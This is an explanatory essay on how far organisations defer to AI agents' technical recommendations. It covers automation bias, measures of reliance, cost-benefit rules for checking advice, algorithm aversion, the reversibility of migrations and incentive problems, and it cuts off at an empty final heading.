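# Organisational over-trust in AI agents' technical recommendations

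## What agents recommend, and what counts as trusting them too much

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in many steps, with tools that let it open files, search, and run code. Cloud companies now sell agents that inspect a customer's computer systems and recommend changes, and managers must decide which to accept. Over-trust here means following an agent's advice further than the quality of the advice and the effort of checking it justify. The definition includes effort because checking takes skilled people's time, and a company that checked everything in full would have little use for the agent.

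### A proposal and a deadline

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets online lets an agent read its code and its cloud hosting accounts. By the next morning, the agent has sent the head of engineering a proposal to split the company's one large program into a dozen smaller ones that run separately, and to move the customer database to another supplier's product. The agent estimates that the changes would cut the annual hosting bill by 30%. The contract for the current database renews on Friday.

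The company is invented, but the products exist. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, says its DevOps Agent uses code repositories, monitoring tools and deployment data to learn how a customer's resources relate to one another, and then identifies improvements. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *AWS seeks to automate cloud optimization with new AI agent* that a newer AWS product, the Well-Architected Agent, recommends changes to single resources, applications and the overall architecture.

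Architecture here means the main parts of a software system, how they connect, and the choices that are hard to change later. It includes whether the ticket company runs one program or twelve, but not the colour of the "buy" button. A migration moves a working system to another language, framework, platform or supplier while keeping its behaviour. If ticket refunds worked before the move and fail after it, engineers call the failure a regression. The 30% is a saving against a baseline, which is an estimate, also produced by the agent, of what hosting would cost if the company changed nothing.

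Recommending a change, deciding on it and carrying it out are separate acts, even when they happen within the hour. The agent recommends. The head of engineering decides, and may override the agent by rejecting its advice after seeing it. Then the company's engineers, or perhaps the same agent, carry out the migration. According to Ghoshal, AWS's newer product can attach commands and configuration changes to its recommendations, which narrows the gap between advice and execution. An agent may move a database without losing a single record, and the company may still regret the move because the old database suited its traffic better. A clean migration is therefore evidence that the agent or engineers carried it out skilfully, but only weak evidence that it was a good idea.

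In everyday use, "trust" names an attitude, but what matters to the ticket company is whether the head of engineering adopts the agent's answer in place of an independent judgement, which is called deference here. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They distinguished trust from reliance, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. They classed the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments as novices, so the findings should be applied cautiously to someone who has run software systems for fifteen years.

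### Automation bias

Concern about this kind of deference is older than language models. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how people use automated aids in flight tasks. Aircraft makers had added these aids to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that they also produced a new kind of error. Behind these errors was what they called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking, even against other evidence.

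*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of that work, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when people act on an aid's wrong instruction without verifying it, or in spite of contrary information. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it. The ticket company would make a commission error if it approved the new database even though last month's load test had shown it was too slow. An omission error would be harder to see. It would happen if the agent's proposal didn't mention that the refund system depends on a feature the new database lacks, and nobody checked because the risks section seemed complete.

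One of Skitka's experiments shows how a useful aid can lead people both to miss events it doesn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that required a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it more than half the time. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

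The aid was useful, but people still relied on it too much. A company that compares its results with and without an agent can miss over-trust entirely, since results may be better with the agent even as avoidable errors accumulate. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%. They underrated the aid and still followed it against better evidence, so correcting people's opinion of a system may not correct how they use it.

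The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency, a lapse in monitoring related to automation bias, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, extend the idea of automation bias to organisations that favour a system's output despite contradictory information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated.

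### Four outcomes, and what an approval rate hides

Advice can be right or wrong, and the company can follow it or override it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The company follows the advice | The company overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance: the company gains from the agent | Under-reliance: the company loses a good proposal |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the company adopts a mistake | Correct self-reliance: the company avoids a mistake |

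Experimenters often use a stricter definition of over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first decided correctly, then saw wrong advice and changed the decision. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it requires a record of what the person thought beforehand, and few managers write down their own view of a database before reading the agent's.

An approval rate includes neither that record nor any information about which proposals were right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a small calculation. In round numbers, suppose an agent makes 300 yes-or-no recommendations, 200 of them right, and two companies each follow 200, an approval rate of 66.7%. The first company follows the 200 right ones, overrides the 100 wrong ones, and decides correctly every time. The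 second follows all 100 wrong ones and 100 of the right ones, overrides the other 100 right ones, and decides correctly a third of the time.

Even a 100% approval rate does not prove that a company trusts an agent too much. If nine in ten of the agent's proposals are good, and finding the bad one would cost more than it saves, approving everything is reasonable. And a head of engineering who had already wanted to replace the database for two years is not deferring to the agent by approving its proposal to do so.

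In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. They define over-reliance as how much more often people side with the AI in those cases than a rational decision-maker would, given the same information. They also distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions. A company could follow the AI at the right rate and still lose a lot by choosing the wrong occasions.

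Guo and colleagues argue for the change because the usual count can give contradictory results. In some experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the advice more. But when researchers sorted the errors, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. Guo and colleagues also measure the loss in payoffs, because siding with the wrong adviser matters little when both options are about equally good.

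Some advice is a number, and then deference comes in degrees. Researchers measure it as weight on advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the head of engineering first guessed that the migration would save 10%, read the agent's figure of 30%, and settled on 25%, they moved 15 of the 20 percentage points towards the agent's figure, a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the person adopted it in full. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), people give outside advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, while about 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate. The paper also cites a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI help, in which the mean weight was about 0.54. The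 weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and negative when people move away from the advice. A high weight does not establish over-trust, because an adviser who is much better informed deserves a weight above 0.5. For yes-or-no choices, researchers use the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, one of several measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists.

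### When a check is worth making

The table of outcomes is of limited use on Wednesday, because the head of engineering will not know for months whether the advice was right. The company can, however, judge that day whether to check the advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats that decision as weighing the benefits of checking against its drawbacks, so accepting advice unexamined may be a deliberate strategy or a lapse of attention.

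Four quantities settle the matter. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from a wrong decision, and c the cost of checking, delay included. Without a check, the expected loss from bad advice is (1 − p) × L. A check removes the fraction d of that loss. It is therefore worth making when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

In this illustrative example, an agent's advice is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), a review by two senior engineers would catch 60% of serious errors (d = 0.6), and a failed migration would cost the ticket company $500,000 in repairs and lost sales. The review is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $500,000, or $30,000. If the engineers' time costs $10,000, the review saves the company $20,000 on average. But if the review would also run past Friday's renewal date, it would commit the company to another term with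 the old supplier, at a cost of $25,000. Checking would then cost $35,000 in total, more than the review is worth, even though the quality of the proposal hasn't changed.

A deadline can thus make less checking reasonable, and a manager who approves quickly under one has not necessarily trusted the agent too much. But this conclusion is sensitive to small changes in p. If the review costs $10,000, it is worthwhile for any p below about 97%. If it costs $35,000, it is worthwhile only for p below about 88%, so a manager who skips it because of the deadline needs to be able to tell whether p is 90% or 88%.

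That is hard to do. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how many error-free audited outputs it takes to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a given level. In Lijo's example, where checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%, it takes 352. The same formula gives 25 for the ticket company under its deadline and 89 without it. An office that drafts short briefs might reach such numbers in a few months. Hardly any company makes 25 comparable database changes, so a company considering one will have to base its value for p on the agent's record elsewhere or on guesswork.

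A worker who overestimates an AI's reliability loses more time than one who underestimates it by the same factor. Lijo models a worker who decides how long to check a draft based on a believed error rate. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per task once the missed errors are accounted for. A worker who underestimates its reliability tenfold loses about 7, because needless checking wastes only the time it takes. The over-trusting worker also looks faster until the errors surface. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-written brief, one of whom spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other just reads it and finishes in six. An experiment in the same paper produced this pattern with an AI model as the reviewer, though people may behave differently. When the model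 was told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

The assumed chance of catching an error is as doubtful as the value of p. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) fitted a model of the same kind to data on clinicians who read chest X-rays with AI help. In its one worked example, based on 38 cases, the clinician's implied chance of detecting and acting on an AI error was about 9%. This is a single example from another field, but if the ticket company's reviewers did no better, their review would be worth $4,650, less than it would cost even without the deadline. Architecture recommendations also take a lot of effort to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts work such as extracting fields from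 documents, where checking takes far less effort than producing the answer, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Judging whether one program or twelve will serve the company better in three years is work of the second kind.

The rule also assumes that a caught error costs nothing further and that reviewers never reject good advice. Huang and colleagues relax the first assumption. They make the benefit of a check depend on whether the person can then do the task correctly, and they subtract the cost of redoing it. For the ticket company, L should therefore be the extra loss from finding the error after the migration rather than before it.

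More consequentially, in their model the person who decides whether to check does not face the same loss, L, as the institution that employs them. Suppose the failed migration would cost the company $500,000 but feel like a $100,000 loss to the head of engineering, whose budget covers the $10,000 review. The review is then worth $6,000 to the head of engineering, which is less than it costs, but still $30,000 to the company if the deadline is ignored. Huang and colleagues call the result rational over-delegation. An organisation can over-trust an agent in this way without any automation bias, even when everyone in it is acting sensibly from their own point of view. The problem can get worse as the AI improves, because people who are poor at checking are more tempted to hand over work they would otherwise have done themselves.

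In an extension of the model, a fixed time budget can also rule out thorough verification and shift people towards less of it. A smaller check may still be worthwhile. If one engineer could spend Thursday testing the new database against a copy of last month's sales, at a cost of $3,000 and with a 20% chance of catching a serious error, that check would be worth $10,000 and would finish before the contract renewed. The deadline can also be questioned. The $25,000 belongs in the calculation because the supplier would actually charge it. If the head of engineering had only promised the board an answer by Friday, and the board could wait a week without loss, the delay would add nothing to c and the full review would still be worth doing.

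## Three views of how far leaders should follow an agent

People who write about AI at work disagree about how far leaders should follow an agent's advice. Some think leaders never weigh the advice properly, because it reaches them in a form that discourages doubt. Others think delay now does more harm than mistakes, so leaders should usually act on the advice. A third group thinks trust in AI is the wrong subject, because if one piece of bad advice can take down a company's website, the company would have the same problem if the advice came from a colleague.

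### Leaders defer too much

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a tool one well-defined task and stays in charge of the reasoning. If the head of engineering at the ticket company decides that cost and speed matter most and asks the agent to compare two databases on those terms, that is offloading. Taking both the criteria and the recommendation from the agent's proposal would be surrender.

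Shaw and Nave argue that people treat the fluency and confidence of AI answers as signs of authority. People therefore accept the answers more readily and are less likely to sense that something is wrong, which would normally make them stop and think. Their confidence rises whether or not the answer is right, so they have no prompt to check it. Shaw and Nave conclude that people's accuracy comes to follow the AI's. In their experiments with reasoning puzzles, people using AI did better than unaided participants when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

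In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article for managers about this research, Shaw says that deferring to an AI differs from deferring to a doctor or lawyer because a human expert covers one field and is not always available. The article adds that human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts listeners to weigh the advice. An AI will answer on any subject at any hour, with few signs of doubt. People who receive its advice may stop admitting doubt too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate.

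Others have applied the argument to business and software. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* that managers who consulted ChatGPT about a share price became more confident and made worse forecasts than managers who talked to their peers. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, thinks most software engineers now move from offloading to surrender without noticing. He says an engineer who has surrendered feels there is nothing left to check.

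Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice in areas such as risk assessment. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

This concession leaves the case against leaders incomplete. Evidence that managers stop thinking shows that they follow agents too far only if the agents are also wrong often enough for it to matter. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, the researchers made the AI wrong on about half the questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real agent misjudges a database. If the ticket company's agent were right 99 times in 100, skipping the $10,000 review would be sensible whether or not the head of engineering had thought about it. Shaw and Nave also note that they used one kind of puzzle and a single session. A manager may have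 a week to decide, colleagues to ask and a reputation to protect.

### Acting fast is usually sensible

The case for speed comes mostly from people who build with agents or sell them. No single writer makes all of it, but their reasons fit together as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are improving so quickly that old reasons for caution go out of date.
2. Delay is costly, because competitors and colleagues with agents do not wait.
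3. People also make mistakes by rejecting good advice from machines.
4. Wrong technical choices have become cheap to reverse.
5. Leaders should therefore usually act on an agent's advice quickly and correct mistakes afterwards.

In *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, Will Larson, an engineering leader at Imprint, gives evidence for the first premise. He writes that one person can now carry out a migration that used to need a team, in about a tenth of the time. One engineer moved Imprint's separate web applications into a single code repository in about a month, doing 95% of the work. In a year, the company went from about six software releases a week to between 200 and 400.

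The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer gives an example of delay. Anthropic built its office assistant Claude Cowork in ten days, and Microsoft needed two to three months to launch a response. A company with such a lead can release a product with rough edges, fix them later and still be ahead. BCG, a consultancy that sells an agent for executive committees, says such agents can save leaders weeks of preparation. It concedes that the data may be imperfect but sees "no reason to wait for perfection". Spiros Xanthos, whose company Resolve AI sells agents for running software, says in McKinsey's *Resolve AI CEO Spiros Xanthos* that the worst response to fast change is to let it paralyse you.

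*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. The team lets most changes through with few compulsory checks because, in his words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

Lopopolo is writing about small code changes, though, and he says the same habit would be irresponsible on a team that produced them slowly. His team built the product around a rigid architecture and used automated checks to reject any code that broke it, rather than relying on quick corrections. He also says that nobody yet knows how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold together over years. A manager who applies his slogan to a choice of database is extending it beyond the small changes he was writing about.

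Larson doesn't rely on being able to reverse decisions either. He wants them to be quick, good and durable, and he thinks judgement matters more when migrations take little effort, because a badly designed change now reaches colleagues sooner and disrupts their understanding of the software they share. BCG tells leaders to be ready to challenge an agent's outputs, and none of the three recommends approving them blindly.

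The first two premises are also in tension. If agents will be much better in six months, the ticket company could wait and get better advice and a cheaper migration. Fast progress makes delay damaging when a competitor is about to take customers, but it can be a reason to wait when the only benefit of migrating is a lower hosting bill.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The third premise has the most research behind it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would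 depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for the next ten students.

People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster in all five studies. The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90% to 97% larger on a task about airline passengers. People who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing a human forecaster make mistakes did not put people off in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues called this pattern algorithm aversion.

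Aversion may cost companies money. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms for forecasting made fewer errors. The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment, since well-run firms may have adopted algorithms sooner.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite, that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same estimate of 163 pounds and could revise their guess. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people. In another experiment,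 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier studies, people who had not seen the model at work also either preferred it or were indifferent, and people became less willing to use it after they saw it make mistakes.

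A company that has never acted on an agent's architecture advice has not seen that advice fail, and may not for a long time, because a poor choice of database can take a year to show. Its managers could therefore trust the agent too much in the first year and too little in the second, when one bad migration may lead them to reject a good proposal.

Experience in the field also affects how much people follow advice. Logg and colleagues asked 301 people recruited online and 70 US national security professionals to make the same estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online group. A head of engineering with fifteen years' experience may give an agent's advice just as little weight.

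This research supports acting on agents' advice only if the advice is good. Dietvorst and colleagues used a model that they knew outperformed the participants, so rejecting it was a mistake. Logg and colleagues also chose mostly accurate advice. In both cases people saw only a number, without the several pages of fluent argument that can accompany an agent's advice. The experiments show that people sometimes reject a better adviser, but they don't test whether an agent is a better adviser than the ticket company's own engineers.

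### How much can a company undo?

The fourth premise, that decisions are easy to reverse, is the newest. The makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved it from one programming language to another. Commenting on the move in May 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto wrote that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

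It reminded Willison of a conversation at a conference with someone whose medium-sized technology company had just used coding agents to rewrite its old iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework for building both from largely shared code. Willison asked why, since agents presumably also make it cheaper to maintain two separate apps. The person said that React Native had improved and now did everything the apps needed, and that the company could just port back if the decision turned out to be wrong.

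This is a second-hand account of an unnamed company, and the rewrite had only just finished. It shows how people now reason about reversing a technical choice, but not what reversing it would cost, because the company had not tried to port back. Willison also doesn't say that an agent recommended React Native. In his account, agents carried out the rewrite, and their low price made the choice feel less risky.

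Cheap reversal would be a powerful argument if it held for decisions in general. For a decision that the company can later undo, the loss L in the checking rule has several parts:

L = (m × t) + r + k

Here m is the monthly cost of the mistake, t is the number of months the company takes to notice and undo it, r is the cost of moving back, and k is whatever moving back cannot restore.

Suppose the wrong database would cost the ticket company $10,000 a month, and agents would have the company back on the old one after two months for $20,000, with no permanent loss. The mistake would then cost $40,000 instead of the $500,000 assumed earlier. With the other figures unchanged, the review would be worth only $2,400, less than its $10,000 cost, so the head of engineering should skip it and watch the results.

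The review becomes worthwhile again once the loss passes about $167,000. Coding agents reduce r much more than they reduce t or k. If the company took fifteen months to return to the old database, the loss would be $170,000 even if nothing was permanently lost. Some choices also make k large. The points below about data formats and contracts are inferred from how these work, not from a study.

Data formats outlast the code that wrote them. Suppose the old database recorded the exact moment of every ticket sale and the new one records only the minute. An agent could make the program work with the old database again over a weekend, but if two people had bought the same seat in the same minute, it couldn't work out who bought it first. Any venues that had meanwhile set up their door scanners for a new kind of ticket code would also have to change them back.

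What a company owes under a contract doesn't depend on its code. If the new supplier had required a commitment and the ticket company still owed $150,000 when it moved back, that debt alone would raise the loss in the two-month example to $190,000 and the value of the review to $11,400. The review would then become worth doing.

The value of staff knowledge is harder to estimate. If the specialists who knew the original iPhone and Android apps leave after the rewrite, there may be nobody who can tell whether a port back has worked. Agents can recover only what someone wrote down. Lopopolo says his team's agents have no access to knowledge in chat threads or people's heads. *Revised rules of engineering leadership* describes a fault at Imprint for which an AI tool suggested reasonable but wrong fixes, because nobody had been collecting the data needed to solve it. Larson takes this as a reason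 to maintain long-lasting teams that know their area well.

People who stay can lose knowledge too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI on maths problems spent less time on them and retained less. This is only an analogy for engineers, but Wharton Executive Education similarly warns managers that unused skills fade unnoticed until someone needs them.

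Security exposure may be the clearest case. An article also called *Cognitive Surrender* describes an engineer at Meta who followed an agent's advice and left company and user data exposed for two hours. Undoing the change ends the exposure but cannot recover any data copied in the meantime.

The argument that a choice is cheap to reverse works best for a change of language or framework, where automated tests can compare the old program with the new one and the data stays where it was. It works less well for a new database or supplier, and hardly at all once a leak has happened. A company can also pay to keep a choice reversible, for example by running the old database alongside the new one for three months or by refusing a long contract. That expense should be included when comparing the cost of reversal with the cost of a review.

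### The fault lies in permissions, review and incentives

Amazon has publicly made a different argument, that AI was not the cause of its incidents. In February 2026, after the *Financial Times* linked an interruption at AWS to an AI coding tool, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. In March, Amazon acknowledged that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki in one incident on its shopping site. It still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

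The general argument behind these statements is that people have always followed bad advice, whether from old wiki pages, consultants, colleagues or machines, and that it does serious damage only where one person can act on it in an important system without anyone else's agreement. On this view, limits on access and review by a second person stop bad advice whatever its source, so a company should repair those controls and not worry about how much its staff trust AI. Amazon did roughly this after the AWS interruption, when it made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

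Skitka's flight simulation gives this some support, since her students did not need a high opinion of the aid to follow it.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks Amazon's statements but accepts much of the reasoning, and does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous. He objects that Amazon laid off thousands of people, pushed the rest to use AI and then blamed them for supervising it badly. Compulsory peer review needs the people the company has been letting go. Quinn therefore adds incentives to the list of faults, and Huang and colleagues' model of over-delegation also implicates them.

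Amazon's managers also appear to have seen something new in AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of an internal note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

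Amazon's explanation and Shaw and Nave's can both be true of the same incident. An engineer accepted wrong advice, and weak controls let it do damage. Whether AI mattered depends on what the engineer would have done without it. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice the date and doubt the advice, but an agent's summary may leave the date out.

A team that reviews six releases a week cannot review 300 with the same care, even if each release is no riskier than before. A reviewer who reads the agent's own confident explanation of a change may also be no more sceptical than the person who asked for the change.

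Access controls also protect less against bad recommendations than against bad actions. Controls that can stop a junior engineer or an agent from deleting the ticket company's database cannot stop the head of engineering from choosing the wrong database, because that choice is theirs to make. For an architecture proposal, the company has to rely on review and incentives, and a review helps only if the reviewer forms an independent opinion.

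### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement turns on facts that researchers can investigate:

- Do people accept AI advice that they should reject, and do experienced people do so as often as novices? If experienced managers catch most bad proposals, Shaw and Nave's argument has little force where it matters most.
- Does a deadline make people defer more than the cost of delay justifies? Those who favour speed can defend a quick approval only if the manager would still have noticed an obvious error.
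- Do staff cuts, targets for AI use and vendors' promises lead companies to approve proposals that their own engineers doubt? If so, Quinn is right to look at incentives before psychology.
- How often is an agent's architecture advice right, compared with what the company's engineers would have proposed? Whether rejecting it counts as aversion or good sense depends on the answer.
- Can agents complete a migration reliably? If they often fail on the way out, a company cannot count on them for the way back.
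- Do companies that migrate get the savings they report, against a sound baseline? Without real savings, a delay costs less than the advocates of speed suppose.
- When a company followed wrong advice and suffered for it, would its controls have stopped the same advice from a person? Amazon's argument needs the answer to be no.
- Which checks catch bad advice at a price worth paying? If a second reviewer usually agrees with the agent, compulsory peer review will slow a company down without protecting it.

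## Do people accept AI advice they should reject?

### Managers and a share price

One experiment tested managers, though they were forecasting a share price rather than choosing software. Parra-Moyano and colleagues showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked each for a private forecast of the price in a month's time. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Afterwards, everyone forecast the price again.

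Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that managers who had consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who had talked to each other lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. Çelebi doesn't give the size of either change in accuracy.

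The researchers judged managers' confidence by whether their forecasts included decimals. Managers became more likely to use decimals after consulting ChatGPT and less likely after talking to peers. This is a rough measure, since a manager who copies a price in dollars and cents from a chatbot's answer may be no surer of it than one who rounds.

The rise in the forecasts is better evidence of over-trust than the loss of accuracy. All the managers forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so the experiment had hundreds of participants but only one outcome. If the price had jumped that month, the same conversations with ChatGPT might have improved the forecasts. But after consulting a version of ChatGPT that had no live market data, managers did abandon estimates they had already written down.

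ChatGPT may have pushed the forecasts up because language models extrapolate recent trends. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their return in the following week, repeating this for 1,283 contests that people had also entered. GPT-4o gave the most weight to the latest weeks, but stocks that had just risen tended to fall back, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to return slightly less. In a separate test, it forecast an average monthly return of 2.0% for stocks that went on to return 1.12%. Prompts that warned it about bias reduced the effect by roughly 30% at best.

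Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave less optimistic answers when given a chart of prices than when given a chart of returns. This fits the Nvidia experiment poorly, because the managers had been looking at prices. Chen and colleagues didn't study the managers' conversations, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

If this is right, it matters for companies that ask several people for an opinion. People also expect trends to continue, but some of their errors may cancel out in a discussion. Managers who have all consulted the same model are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Asking a different model may not help much. When Chen and colleagues gave the same market data to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with GPT-4o's.

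### Puzzles with rigged advice

To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to control which advice is bad. Shaw and Nave did this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

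In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. For 238 of them, the survey included a chatbot that they could consult or ignore; the other 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
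|---|---|---|---|
| People consult it | – | 54.4% of puzzles | 52.8% of puzzles |
| People who consult it follow its answer | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| People answer correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Good advice therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by about 15. Confidence averaged 77.0% among people with the chatbot and 65.3% among those without it, and didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI followed the wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. Two further experiments, with time pressure and with payment for correct answers, changed the size of the effect but did not remove it.

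The 15-point drop is a better guide to the harm than the 79.8% figure, which attracts the most attention but overstates the chatbot's effect. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are tempted to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" the bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. The experiment also can't show how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, because nobody recorded an answer before consulting the chatbot.

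The same people also failed to use good advice. Everyone could ask the chatbot, but when it had the right answer, they still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mostly because they often didn't ask.

The chatbot probably helped people overall. It was wrong about half the time, and averaging people's accuracy when it was right and when it was wrong gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people on their own. If those two rates stayed the same however reliable the chatbot was, people would do better with it than without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave's result is therefore compatible with giving people AI advice, but it shows that people who consult an AI are poor at noticing when it is wrong.

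### Saying "I don't know"

A manager can also postpone the decision. The ticket company could tell its agent, "We don't know whether the new database is fast enough, so we'll test it before choosing." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that people are much less likely to respond this way when an AI has already given them an answer.

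In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that the AI model would almost always be wrong. In one experiment with 310 people, participants who could consult the AI declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for those without it.

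People also gave up answers they would have got right. In a second experiment, with 812 people, those without AI answered 28% of questions correctly, while those with AI answered only 10% correctly, even though they attempted more. Average confidence rose from about 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten cents, people consulted the AI a little less and got 17% right, about half the share that people without AI got right under the same payments. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

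The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the fall from 44% to 3% alongside the rise in confidence, but the two results come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI said "I don't know" to only 17% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people how confident they are encourages them to guess.

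Answering a trivia question with ten cents at stake is a much smaller decision than signing a database contract. The larger limitation is that the AI was wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues made it wrong this often so that nobody could call relying on it sensible. They note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. If it did, some of the lost caution would do no harm, because the AI would have supplied a correct answer.

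### When correcting takes work

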